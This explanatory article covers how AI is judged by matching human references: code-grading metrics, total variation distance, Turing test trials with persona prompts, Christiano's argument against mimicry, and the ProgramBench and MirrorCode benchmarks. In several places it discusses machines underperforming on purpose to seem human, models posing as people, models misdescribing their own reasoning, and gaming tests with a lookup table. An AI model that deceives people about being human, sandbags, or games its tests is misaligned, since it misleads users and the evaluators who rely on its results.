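# Judging AI by whether its output matches, or passes for, a human-made original

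## What it means to match a human-made reference

Many tests of artificial intelligence (AI) score a system by comparing its output with something a person made. The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, compares a machine's typed conversation with a person's. Newer tests compare a model's bug fix with the programmer's, its answer to a maths problem with the answer key, or its pictures with photographs. A system can pass because it has the ability the test is meant to measure, but it can also pass by reproducing something from its training data or by producing the signs its judge was looking for.

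A program can closely resemble a working reference program and still be less useful than one that looks different. *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2025) gives an example using a function that checks whether a word is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same backwards. The reference program compares each letter with the letter in the mirrored position and returns False at the first mismatch. A second version changes "not equal" to "equal", so it wrongly returns False at the first match. A third version gives the right answer with a single line that compares the word with its own reversal.

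They then score each version against the original on looks, measured by the similarity of the text and grammatical structure, and on behaviour, measured by the share of test inputs on which the two programs return the same result. The broken near-copy scores 0.99 on looks and 0.00 on behaviour, while the one-line rewrite scores 0.48 and 1.00. A grader who went by looks would therefore choose the broken program over the working one. The zero covers only the inputs their software generated; given "abca", for example, both the original and the broken copy return False.

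The original program is the *reference*, the human-made standard of comparison. The *function* of an output is what it is for, stated so that someone can check it without the reference. Here, the function is to return True exactly when the word reads the same both ways. The *judge* is whoever or whatever makes the comparison, such as a person, a test suite, a statistic or a trained detector. Failing the one-line rewrite would be a *false rejection*, because the rewrite does the job and is rejected only for differing from the reference. Passing the near-copy would be a *false acceptance*.

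Automatic graders can score a wrong program that resembles the reference above a correct one that doesn't. Dristi and Dwyer tested four metrics for generated code on pairs of programs that behave alike and on near-copies that behave differently. All four scored the near-copies higher on average. CodeBLEU, the most widely used of the four, averaged 0.97 for the near-copies and 0.49 for the pairs that behave alike. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had already found that right and wrong programs got overlapping scores on BLEU, an older measure of how many word sequences a text shares with a reference. They instead graded OpenAI's Codex model with unit tests, which are short checks that run the code on chosen inputs.

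Running the code also has a weakness, since a few inputs may not expose a fault. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of the automatic graders that developers use to train language models in *Checking the Checkers*. They found that rule-based programs that match a final answer against a key mostly err by rejecting right answers, while unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs.

### Why evaluators use references

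To grade output by its function, someone first has to write down what that function is. A sentence is enough for a palindrome checker, but a large program could need a book, and it is unclear what one would write for a good conversation. Software testers call this the oracle problem, because for most real programs nobody knows the right outputs in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) describes a partial solution that uses a second program in place of a written specification. Testers run two programs that should agree and treat any disagreement as a possible bug.

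*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea. A model receives a working program and its documentation, and must write code that behaves the same way, with no instructions about how to structure it. The behaviour score in the palindrome example uses the same method. So a reference can support a test of function, as long as the judge compares what the programs do and ignores how they were written.

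References also let a training run check millions of answers against a key without a human grader, which is part of the appeal that Gupta and Joshi describe. A reference can also make a judge more accurate, even when the judge doesn't require the output to match it. *SWE-Cycle* (2026) compares two versions of an AI grader for code changes, one that saw the human programmer's solution and one that didn't. On implementation tasks, the grader without the solution passed 14.3% of the wrong submissions, 1.6 times the rate of the grader that had it. The grader with the solution wrongly failed no more than 0.3% of the correct ones.

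Turing, by contrast, used a human reference so that he could run his test without defining thinking. As Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?*, Turing thought the words "machine" and "think" were too uncertain to support the question of whether machines can think, so he replaced it with an observable comparison.

### Four kinds of comparison

"Matching" covers several different comparisons, and a system can pass one while failing another.

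The strictest kind of match requires the same output as the reference. It suits questions with one right answer, though even there the judge has to decide what counts as the same. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number written as different strings. *TinyV* (2025) describes a checker that rejected "f(x)=2x" because the reference answer had spaces in it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports that four set-ups of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, all of them mathematically identical to the reference answer. A looser match can accept wrong answers. One of the four set-ups tolerated a relative difference of one part in ten thousand, so it accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000.

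When many outputs would be acceptable, evaluators can compare a collection of machine outputs with a collection of human ones. They measure how close the two statistical distributions are, for example with the Fréchet distance for images. A good score applies to the machine outputs as a group and can't be used to judge any single output.

In Turing-style trials, a judge tries to say which source an item came from, and the system succeeds if the judge can't. In other trials, the judge says only which item they like better or agree with more. A system can do well in one kind of trial and poorly in the other. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, showed people short justifications of moral choices, some written by humans and some by models of the GPT-3.5 generation. Participants identified the source correctly 71% of the time for the newer of two models. Yet in the most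 wrenching dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save five, they agreed with that model's answers more often than with the human ones.

### How well the best judge can do

Whether a judge can tell two sources apart depends on the judge's skill. A definition that doesn't depend on skill has to use the best possible judge.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, draws one item from the human source or the machine source accordingly, and asks a judge to name the source. A judge who knew exactly how often each source produces each item would always name the likelier one. For any item x, that judge errs only when the less likely source produced it, which contributes half of the smaller probability to the overall error. Adding this up over all items, Schnell arrives at a standard result of decision theory:

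chance that the best judge is right = 1/2 + TV/2

TV is the *total variation distance* between the two sources. To compute it, take the difference between the two probabilities of each possible item, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the total:

TV = 1/2 × Σ |P_human(x) − P_machine(x)|

*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) defines total variation distance (TV) as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of items. TV is 0 when the sources are identical and 1 when they never produce the same thing. *Distinguishability* is the best judge's advantage over guessing, which equals TV/2.

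Suppose a judge sees only whether a message contains a typo, and 30% of human messages and 10% of machine messages contain one. The judge calls messages with a typo human and the rest machine. The judge is then right about 30% of the human messages and 90% of the machine messages, or 60% overall if there are equal numbers of each. The total variation distance (TV) is half of 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.2, so no judge working from typos alone can do better than (1 + 0.2)/2, or 60%.

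If the machine's developers raise its typo rate to 50%, the same judge still correctly identifies 30% of the human messages but now only 50% of the machine's, for an overall accuracy of 40%.

| Machine's typo rate (human rate 30%) | Judge who reads typos as human | Best judge using typos | TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% right | 60% right | 0.2 |
| 30% | 50% right | 50% right | 0 |
| 50% | 40% right | 60% right | 0.2 |

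The machine in the bottom row is exactly as distinguishable as the one in the top row. A judge who noticed that the bottom-row machine makes more typos than the human could reverse the rule and be right 60% of the time. If the judge instead saw one message from each source, picked the one with a typo as the human's, and tossed a coin when both or neither had one, the machine would win 60% of the rounds. A score above 50%, such as the 73% that GPT-4.5 reached in a 2025 Turing test, therefore does not show that a machine is indistinguishable from a human, since two identical sources would each score 50% with any judge.

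In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and lodging sites were written by a human or a machine. In the three main experiments, people were right 50 to 52% of the time, as if the two kinds of text were indistinguishable. However, a simple rule based on which texts other readers had marked as nonsensical or repetitive identified the source correctly 58.8% of the time. Participants had usable cues but also relied on misleading ones, such as taking family topics as a sign of human writing. The researchers then used the participants' judging habits to select machine texts. Readers called 65.7% of these texts human, compared with 51.7% of the texts people had written.

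Judges disagree about whether errors suggest a human or a machine writer. In that study, people tended to take grammatical mistakes as a sign of a machine, although the human texts contained more of them. In the moral-judgment study, people took typos as a sign of a human writer. Garcia and colleagues had a model shorten the older model's answers and add typos to match the human rate. Detection fell but stayed above chance, and participants still treated typos as a sign of a human writer, even though they were now equally common in both sets of answers.

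TV also depends on what the judge sees. A judge who can choose questions and follow up on odd answers can steer the exchange towards points where the sources differ. Schnell shows that this freedom can raise the best achievable accuracy and never lowers it. More material also helps. Given 100 messages from one source, the first typo judge would expect about 30 with typos if the source is a person and about 10 if it is the machine, and would seldom confuse the two. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves more generally that if the two sources differ at all, TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 as the collections grow.

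What counts as a match also depends on which humans made the reference. Schnell points out that there is no single distribution of human writing, since schoolchildren, novelists and scientists working in a second language write differently. In one study Schnell discusses, seven AI-text detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%.

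### Failing to find a difference

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the true rates. In practice, evaluators estimate them from a trial. If the trial finds no statistically significant difference between the judges' accuracy and guessing, that doesn't show that people can't tell the outputs apart, though it is often reported that way. Suppose the 60% judge assesses 20 messages and gets 12 right. A standard test finds no significant difference from guessing, but the result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from a little over 40% to more than 75%. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that such a result can mean either that no meaningful difference exists or that one exists and the study was too small or too noisy to detect it.

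To claim that AI output matches a human reference, an evaluator needs evidence that any difference is small, not just a failure to detect one. Before collecting data, the evaluator declares an *equivalence margin*, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Say the judges' accuracy must lie within 5 percentage points of 50%. Two one-sided tests then try to rule out an accuracy of 55% or more and an accuracy of 45% or less. If both succeed at the usual 5% level, the evaluator may claim equivalence within that margin. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval must fit entirely between 45% and 55%. A trial of 20 messages is too small to produce an interval that narrow. About 860 independent judgments would give two identical sources an 80% chance of passing, and halving the margin would quadruple the number needed.

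Choosing the margin takes judgment. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, bases it on the smallest effect worth caring about. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which considers replacing one of several human annotators with a language model, bases it on how much the humans differ among themselves. That is realistic, but it makes the test easier to pass when the annotators disagree more.

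Evaluators often don't set a margin in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had declared a numerical margin beforehand. The reference there is another model, but the same logic applies to a human-made one. Similar totals also hid different behaviour in Singh's own experiment, where two compressed versions of a model finished 0.58 points apart on a maths test, but one was right and the other wrong on 17.7% of the questions.

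A larger sample reduces only sampling error. A judge who never looks at typos could score 50% over a million messages, and the result would pass any equivalence test even though the total variation distance was still 0.2. Such a trial supports a claim about that judge, and it supports calling the messages "indistinguishable" only if no other judge could do better.

Evaluators should want equivalence only for some tasks. By default, *AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether a language model may label data alongside people, requires only that the model not reduce the panel's agreement by more than a set margin, so a model that labels more consistently than people passes. When the labels should preserve human variation, the method adds a second condition that also fails a model for raising agreement too far. Adding this condition lowered the pass rate of better-than-human models from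 98.4% to 3.0%.

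## The Turing test: passing for a person in conversation

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, starts with a game for three people. An interrogator in a separate room puts typed questions to a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. The machine is therefore compared with how often a man fools interrogators. Most later experimenters have used a simpler game, in which a machine and a person both claim to be the person and the machine passes if interrogators do no better than guessing.

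Typing hides voices and bodies, which Turing did not want to affect the result. Interrogators may otherwise ask about anything, and Turing's sample questions request a sonnet, a chess move and a sum. The sample answer to 34957 + 70764, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't remark on the error, but later in the paper he addresses the claim that an interrogator could expose a machine by setting arithmetic problems, because the machine would never get one wrong. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes chosen to confuse the interrogator.

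A second example in the paper involves the differential analyser, a calculating machine whose results were slightly inexact. Turing suggests that a digital computer asked for the value of π could pass for one by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, giving 3.14 only 55% of the time. In both examples, the machine does the task worse than it could in order to match the reference. If the job were arithmetic, failing a machine because it adds too accurately would be a false rejection.

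Turing saw that the test might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if someone can build a machine that plays the game well. On this view, a pass is supposed to count in the machine's favour, while a failure may mean only that the machine thinks differently. But this assumes that a machine couldn't pass without thinking, and Turing gives no reason in his reply to believe that.

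Turing's defence against copying is to question the machine about what it wrote. He notes that oral exams already use the game, with one player removed, to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the interrogator asks a machine that has written a sonnet why it chose "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine answers that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Even a machine that had stored the sonnet could hardly have stored a good reply to every question someone might ask about it.

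### Jones and Bergen's trial

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; preprint 2025) provides the best-known evidence of an AI system passing the test. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the witness and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was the person. The results cover 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

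Jones and Bergen gave the language models one of two prompts. In the minimal prompt, they told the model that it was taking part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it context, such as recent news and the instructions that the human players had received. In the persona prompt, they also asked the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this character after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received only the minimal prompt.

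The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the AI system as the human.

| System and prompt | Overall | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 21% | 17% | 25% |

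With its 73%, GPT-4.5 beat the real people at seeming human to these interrogators. As in the typo example, a score so far above 50% doesn't show that the two were indistinguishable. Jones and Bergen point out that people also differ in how human they seem, so one of two human witnesses might regularly beat the other. That is true of a particular pair, but if both witnesses were people drawn at random from the same group, their win rates would average out to 50% over many games, whereas GPT-4.5 won 73%.

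The 56% for LLaMa, a model from Meta, averages two different results. The Prolific interrogators preferred LLaMa to the real person significantly more than half the time. Among the undergraduates, its 45% was not significantly different from 50%, the closest either model came to a match when using the persona. However, that figure comes from only 108 games and is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%, so it would fail an equivalence test with a margin of five points. As evidence that their interrogators weren't simply guessing, Jones and Bergen cite the 77% of games in which interrogators picked the person over ELIZA. That result shows they could detect a crude imitation, but it is little evidence of whether they could detect a good one.

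Jones and Bergen ran the game again to test whether five minutes was too short, this time with 205 new Prolific participants who had to talk for the full 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. The extra time did not help interrogators identify GPT-5 or LLaMa. With the persona prompt, interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, compared with 17% for ELIZA. GPT-5's result was only marginally above chance after a statistical correction.

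### What the interrogators went by

Few interrogators asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and probed the witness's opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's style of language (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%), and many reported only a gut feeling.

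Interrogators were most accurate when they used one of two rarer approaches. They either typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a *jailbreak*, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these methods improved accuracy or whether skilled interrogators happened to use them. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches, and they suggest this is because the training data are full of writing about things like being in love. If so, the model's success on those questions is close to copying, since a good answer requires only familiarity with what people have already written.

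Verdicts were also unusually accurate when interrogators judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something. A language model can supply far more facts than most people know, so to pass it has to appear ignorant of things most people wouldn't know, much as Turing's machine had to make arithmetic mistakes.

Interrogators picked ELIZA, which matches patterns in what the user types and returns stock phrases, as the human 23% of the time. Many chose it because it was nothing like the AI they knew, though some were perhaps careless. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". By 2025 people associated AI with fluent and polite answers, so a program too primitive to give them could seem human without being designed to exploit that expectation.

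### A stricter version of the game

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, got a very different result by following Turing's 1950 paper more closely. They ran 37 games in which GPT-4-Turbo competed with a person, and 37 in which a man pretended to be a woman, all without a time limit. Interrogators identified the computer in 36 of its 37 games (97%), but the man in only 16 of his 37 (43%). By Turing's standard, the machine must fool people as often as the man does, so GPT-4-Turbo failed badly.

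Temtsin and colleagues object to five-minute games. The figure comes from Turing's forecast that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. They argue that later experimenters mistook this prediction for a rule. Their own interrogators took about 14 minutes on average in games with the computer, and only 4 of all 74 games ended within five minutes.

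The choice of model and prompt seems to explain the difference between the two studies better than the length of the games does. Time probably wasn't the cause, since interrogators who took longer in the Temtsin games were no more likely to be right, and Jones and Bergen's models still passed as human in 15-minute games. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, and told it to write in formal language, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors. Jones and Bergen's interrogators caught GPT-4o, which had no persona, 79% of the time. Temtsin and colleagues didn't try a casual persona, so we can't tell from their result whether a model with one would have passed in their longer games.

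Temtsin and colleagues object to personas. In 2014 the organisers of a competition announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its limited conversation. Temtsin and colleagues thought the slangy young character in Jones and Bergen's earlier, two-party test strongly resembled Goostman, and suggested that the character might be the reason for the pass.

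Jones and Bergen reply that every system needs some kind of instructions. A model with no prompt would fail trivially by saying it was an AI, and developers could train a model to play the character without a prompt. This seems a fair answer to the charge of cheating. They also argue, less convincingly, that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. If interrogators judge by slang and typing style, a machine that shows more of both than the average participant can win most of its games on style alone. Jones and Bergen partly concede this when they remark that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

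Another complaint is that the judges were untrained. *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the preprint, argues that AI should not be said to have passed until it does so under harder conditions. Jones and Bergen agree that interrogators might be more accurate if they were experts, were offered cash rewards or could practice with feedback, and leave this to future work. In their data, interrogators who knew more about language models or used chatbots more frequently were no more accurate. It is also unclear whether expert judges would be more faithful to Turing. Temtsin and colleagues excluded experts because Turing said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines, and their amateurs still identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine almost every time.

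### Trials since then

GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1 and GPT-5 are all old models by the end of 2026. Later trials have mostly changed the format of the test, so it is hard to say whether the newest models would do better in Jones and Bergen's game.

In the largest study, *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) examined whether people miss a difference between human and AI answers or whether there is none. The study used written answers rather than live chat. Each of 3,824 people read a short story about a social situation and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. The researchers kept only correct answers, so nobody could identify the machine by its mistakes, and they did not tell GPT-5 to imitate a person.

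People found GPT-5 harder to spot than GPT-4. On a scale of sensitivity where 0 means guessing, their score for picking out the AI answer fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. When the task was to pick out the human answer, it fell from 1.10 to 0.27. Yet a simple statistical model using 12 features of the text, such as typos and punctuation, still distinguished GPT-5's answers from the human ones about 92% of the time, so the text contained most of the information needed to tell them apart, but people weren't using it. Many judged by length, which had helped identify GPT-4's answers but was no longer a useful clue. GPT-5 was a much better judge than the people, scoring about 2 on both tasks.

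As a judge, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer both when asked which came from an AI and when asked which came from a human. The longer answer was usually the AI's, so GPT-4 did worse than guessing on the second question. Like the interrogators who preferred GPT-4.5 to real people, it responded to a real difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that AI passed a live Turing test in Finland, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the true share of correct verdicts, leaving out undecided ones, could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 67%. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real group discussions from generated ones in the style of social media. They picked the human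 discussion 61% of the time, and Llama 3 70B fooled them more often than GPT-4o did.

Machines do worse when they have to speak. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of spoken conversation, judges took GPT-4o for a person in 25.9% of English dialogues, Claude Sonnet 4 in 22.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 19.0%. Turing had the players type so that tone of voice wouldn't help the interrogator, and these results suggest voice would help a good deal.

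Researchers have also replaced people with AI models in parts of the test. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations to test whether AI models can identify the human, although the models read finished transcripts and so can't question the participants themselves. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) uses more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but has them imitate and judge one another, so it gives no evidence about passing for a person.

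### What a pass implies

People who accept that language models have passed still disagree about what this shows. Some infer that the models think. Others side with the philosopher John Searle, who argued in his Chinese Room thought experiment that a system could give all the right answers by following rules for handling symbols, without understanding any of them. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) argues that part of the dispute comes from talking about "the" Turing test when there are many similar tests with different rules and judges.

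Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, distinguishes two kinds of judge. A "credulous" judge has an ordinary conversation and doesn't notice, or doesn't care, that the other party is a machine. An "incredulous" judge is an expert who probes for weaknesses and has views about what intelligence requires. Rapaport thinks language models have won over the general public but not most experts. The verdict therefore depends on the judge as well as the machine. Jones and Bergen similarly conclude from their data that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person, or fails to fit their idea of an AI.

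Rapaport goes further and argues that how a system passes is irrelevant, since the judge sees only the output. This is true of the verdict, but most people who cite a pass use it as evidence of something else, such as the ability to reason or to do a person's job. For that purpose, how the system passed matters a great deal, because winning votes with slang gives no reason to expect good reasoning. Rapaport's main practical worry is that people already take what language models write at face value, which is risky whether or not the models have passed any test.

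Turing's remedy was to keep asking questions, as in an oral exam. Rapaport doubts that this works with language models, because a model's account of why it gave an answer may be a rationalisation produced afterwards. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence for that doubt. They asked the judge to explain each verdict, then compared the explanations with the features that actually predicted the verdicts. GPT-5 named many of the right features but got the direction of some wrong. For example, it said it treated greater detail as a sign of AI, when in practice it treated detail as a sign of a human. People were worse judges than GPT-5 but described their own reasons more accurately. A fluent explanation is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than Turing hoped, at least when a model is explaining its own reasoning.

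### Christiano's argument against mimicry

Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to answer as a person naturally would. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has asked what happens when the machine can't do that. The question matters outside the Turing test because developers train many systems to imitate people, including translation systems that copy human translators (Christiano 2016, *How common is imitation?*).

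In *Against mimicry*, a post from the same blog, Christiano considers an AI system that predicts what its user would do and does it. This approach is attractive for safety because the system should never do anything the user wouldn't. But it runs into problems when the system lacks an ability the user has. Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses. The robot takes 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. Christiano argues that under many natural definitions of the best imitation, the robot should knock the pile over every time, because the person sometimes does that but never stacks the blocks so slowly.

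We can check this with the measures introduced earlier. Suppose a judge sees one attempt, equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, and knows how often each produces a quick success, a slow success or a collapse.

| Robot's behaviour | Best judge is right | Robot and person do the same thing | Blocks stacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always collapses the pile | 97.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, collapses 5% | 97.5% | 0.25% | 95% |
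| Always stacks slowly | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Christiano is right that the robot should always fail if the aim is to do the same thing as the person as often as possible. The conclusion is a little too strong if the aim is to be hard to distinguish from the person, because a robot that always fails is no harder to detect than one that usually succeeds. This measure therefore gives no reason to prefer either robot, which is still a serious defect because only one of them ever does the job. The most useful robot comes last on both measures. It would have to fail sometimes to become harder to detect, just as Turing's machine would have to add mistakes to its sums.

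The result also depends on what the judge can see. If the judge sees only whether the blocks end up standing, slow and quick successes look the same, and the robot that succeeds 95% of the time becomes a perfect match. The problem therefore comes from comparing things that don't matter to the task, such as speed here. An evaluator could leave them out, but would first have to decide what the task requires, which is most of the work of grading the function directly.

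Christiano gives a second example in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, in which a learning system plays a video game and a trained judge tries to tell it from a human player. The human sometimes collects a star, which the system can't learn to do reliably. The judge may learn that whoever collects a star is human. The system then spends its time chasing stars and scores few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Christiano suggests that the human find out what the judge relies on and stop doing it, so that the judge has to learn a different rule. This is possible in a game but would be hard in conversation, where the judge relies on many cues, often unconsciously.

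The argument applies less strongly to language models, because it needs a gap between what the machine can do and what the person can do, and that gap is much smaller in a short typed chat than it is for a clumsy robot. GPT-4.5, for example, could already converse competently when it won. Still, researchers make a similar move when they choose a persona for a model, because they look for a person whose conversation it can match convincingly. Eugene Goostman is the clearest case, since a 13-year-old writing in a second language can be vague, ignorant and ungrammatical without arousing suspicion.

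Christiano's argument is about whether imitation is useful, and it leaves open whether imitation is safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people would threaten human extinction. Even if they are right, the robot could still drop the blocks every time. Christiano's fallback is to train the system to maximise either a good outcome or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour, though he acknowledges that maximising brings problems too.

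### What the test rewards

The persona's effect is the clearest evidence of what makes a model pass. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without the persona and 73% with it. Its knowledge and reasoning ability were the same in both conditions, so the extra wins came from how it presented itself. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants. Jones and Bergen had worked out for the models how to appear human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen comments that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that would take.

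Some competence is still necessary. ELIZA couldn't use a persona, and its share fell to 17% in the 15-minute games. Keeping up a character through a median of 22 messages, with a stranger who may ask anything, requires a command of language that no program had in the 1960s. But once a machine can converse about as well as an ordinary person, more ability doesn't improve its result. It then gains by matching what the interrogator expects of people, and it has to hide anything it does better than they do.

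## Rebuilding a program from its behaviour: ProgramBench and MirrorCode

A judge can compare two programs more strictly than two conversations, by giving both programs the same input and checking whether their outputs match. Two benchmarks from 2026 use this method to test whether AI can build whole programs. In each, an *agent*, which is a language model that can run commands on a computer and read the results, has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released ProgramBench in May. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, released MirrorCode in June. Rein (2026) had announced preliminary MirrorCode results in April.

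### How the task works

One of the programs that agents have to rebuild in ProgramBench is DuckDB, a command-line database. The agent starts with the finished program and its user documentation. It can run DuckDB on any input, but file permissions stop it from reading the machine code. It might load a small table, run a query and note what DuckDB prints. After many such trials, it writes a new program in a language of its choice, along with a build script. The evaluators then run the new program on tests the agent has never seen.

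In one of those tests, a table gives Alice the value 100 and Bob the value 200, and the program has to list everyone whose value is above 150. The rebuild passes if it finishes without an error and prints "Bob" but not "Alice", however it arrives at the answer.

The original program is both the specification and the standard for judging the agent's version, and the agent has to work out which inputs to try on it. Yang and colleagues examined four of the models closely and found that these models spent 23% to 34% of their actions running or inspecting the original.

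### How the two benchmarks differ

MirrorCode follows the same steps as ProgramBench, but it uses fewer programs, gives the agent more help and allows much larger budgets. It sets these budgets in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| Tests | 248,853 in total; median 770 per program | Hundreds to thousands per program |
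| Source of the tests | An AI agent wrote about 80% and took the rest from the projects' own tests | The projects' own tests, real-world data and AI-assisted tests |
| Tests the agent can see | None | About two-thirds |
| What has to match | Selected results, such as printed text, files and error codes | Everything the program prints, exactly |
| Limit per attempt | 1,000 steps and 6 hours | At launch, 1 billion tokens for all but the largest programs, and no time limit |
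| Needed to solve a task | Every test | Every test |

The agent that wrote ProgramBench's tests could read the original program's source code, which the agents taking the tests can't. It checked which lines its tests ran, then wrote more tests to reach the rest. On average, the finished tests ran 79.7% of a program's lines, compared with 56.8% for the project developers' own tests. Yang and colleagues discarded any test that the original didn't pass every time, and any that a dummy program passed. They also used a checker to flag weak tests, such as those that accept any program that runs without crashing. A dummy program passed 18.5% of the tests on average before they added the checker, and 3.7% afterwards.

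Some weak tests seem to have got past the checker. Its rules treat a search for fewer than 15 characters as a serious fault, yet the DuckDB test looks only for "Bob" and "Alice". A rebuild that printed those names in a garbled table would be falsely accepted. It would fail on MirrorCode, where every character has to match, including in error messages.

In *MirrorCode*, Epoch AI lets the agent check its work against most of the tests as often as it likes, but hides an average of 34% of them. The benchmark's page explains that an agent that could see every test could pass them all with a lookup table, a program that only stores each test input with its expected output. A lookup table built from the visible tests would fail the hidden ones.

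ProgramBench's larger number of programs was deliberate. John Yang, one of its creators, said on the podcast BenchTalks that earlier case studies had each covered only a few programs and used different set-ups. He wanted a standard test with enough tasks to produce meaningful statistics. In a benchmark of 25 programs, each program accounts for four percentage points of the score.

### Results

When Yang and colleagues released ProgramBench, none of the nine models they had tested solved a single task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on six of the 200 programs. The models did best on small utilities and worst on large systems such as FFmpeg, which converts audio and video, and the interpreter for the programming language PHP.

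The first success came within a week. On 12 May, Lieret (2026), another of the benchmark's creators, announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a task at both reasoning settings he reported, "high" and "xhigh". One solution was in C and the other in Python, so a comparison of their code would have shown little in common, but both matched the original's behaviour on every test.

Models did much better on MirrorCode, and could already rebuild most of its programs when it launched. In Epoch AI's main example, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. On one of the largest programs, a model worked for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600.

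In the newsletter *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar. Clark also reported in late July that the hardest tasks were still unsolved. Newer models have not always been cheaper. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

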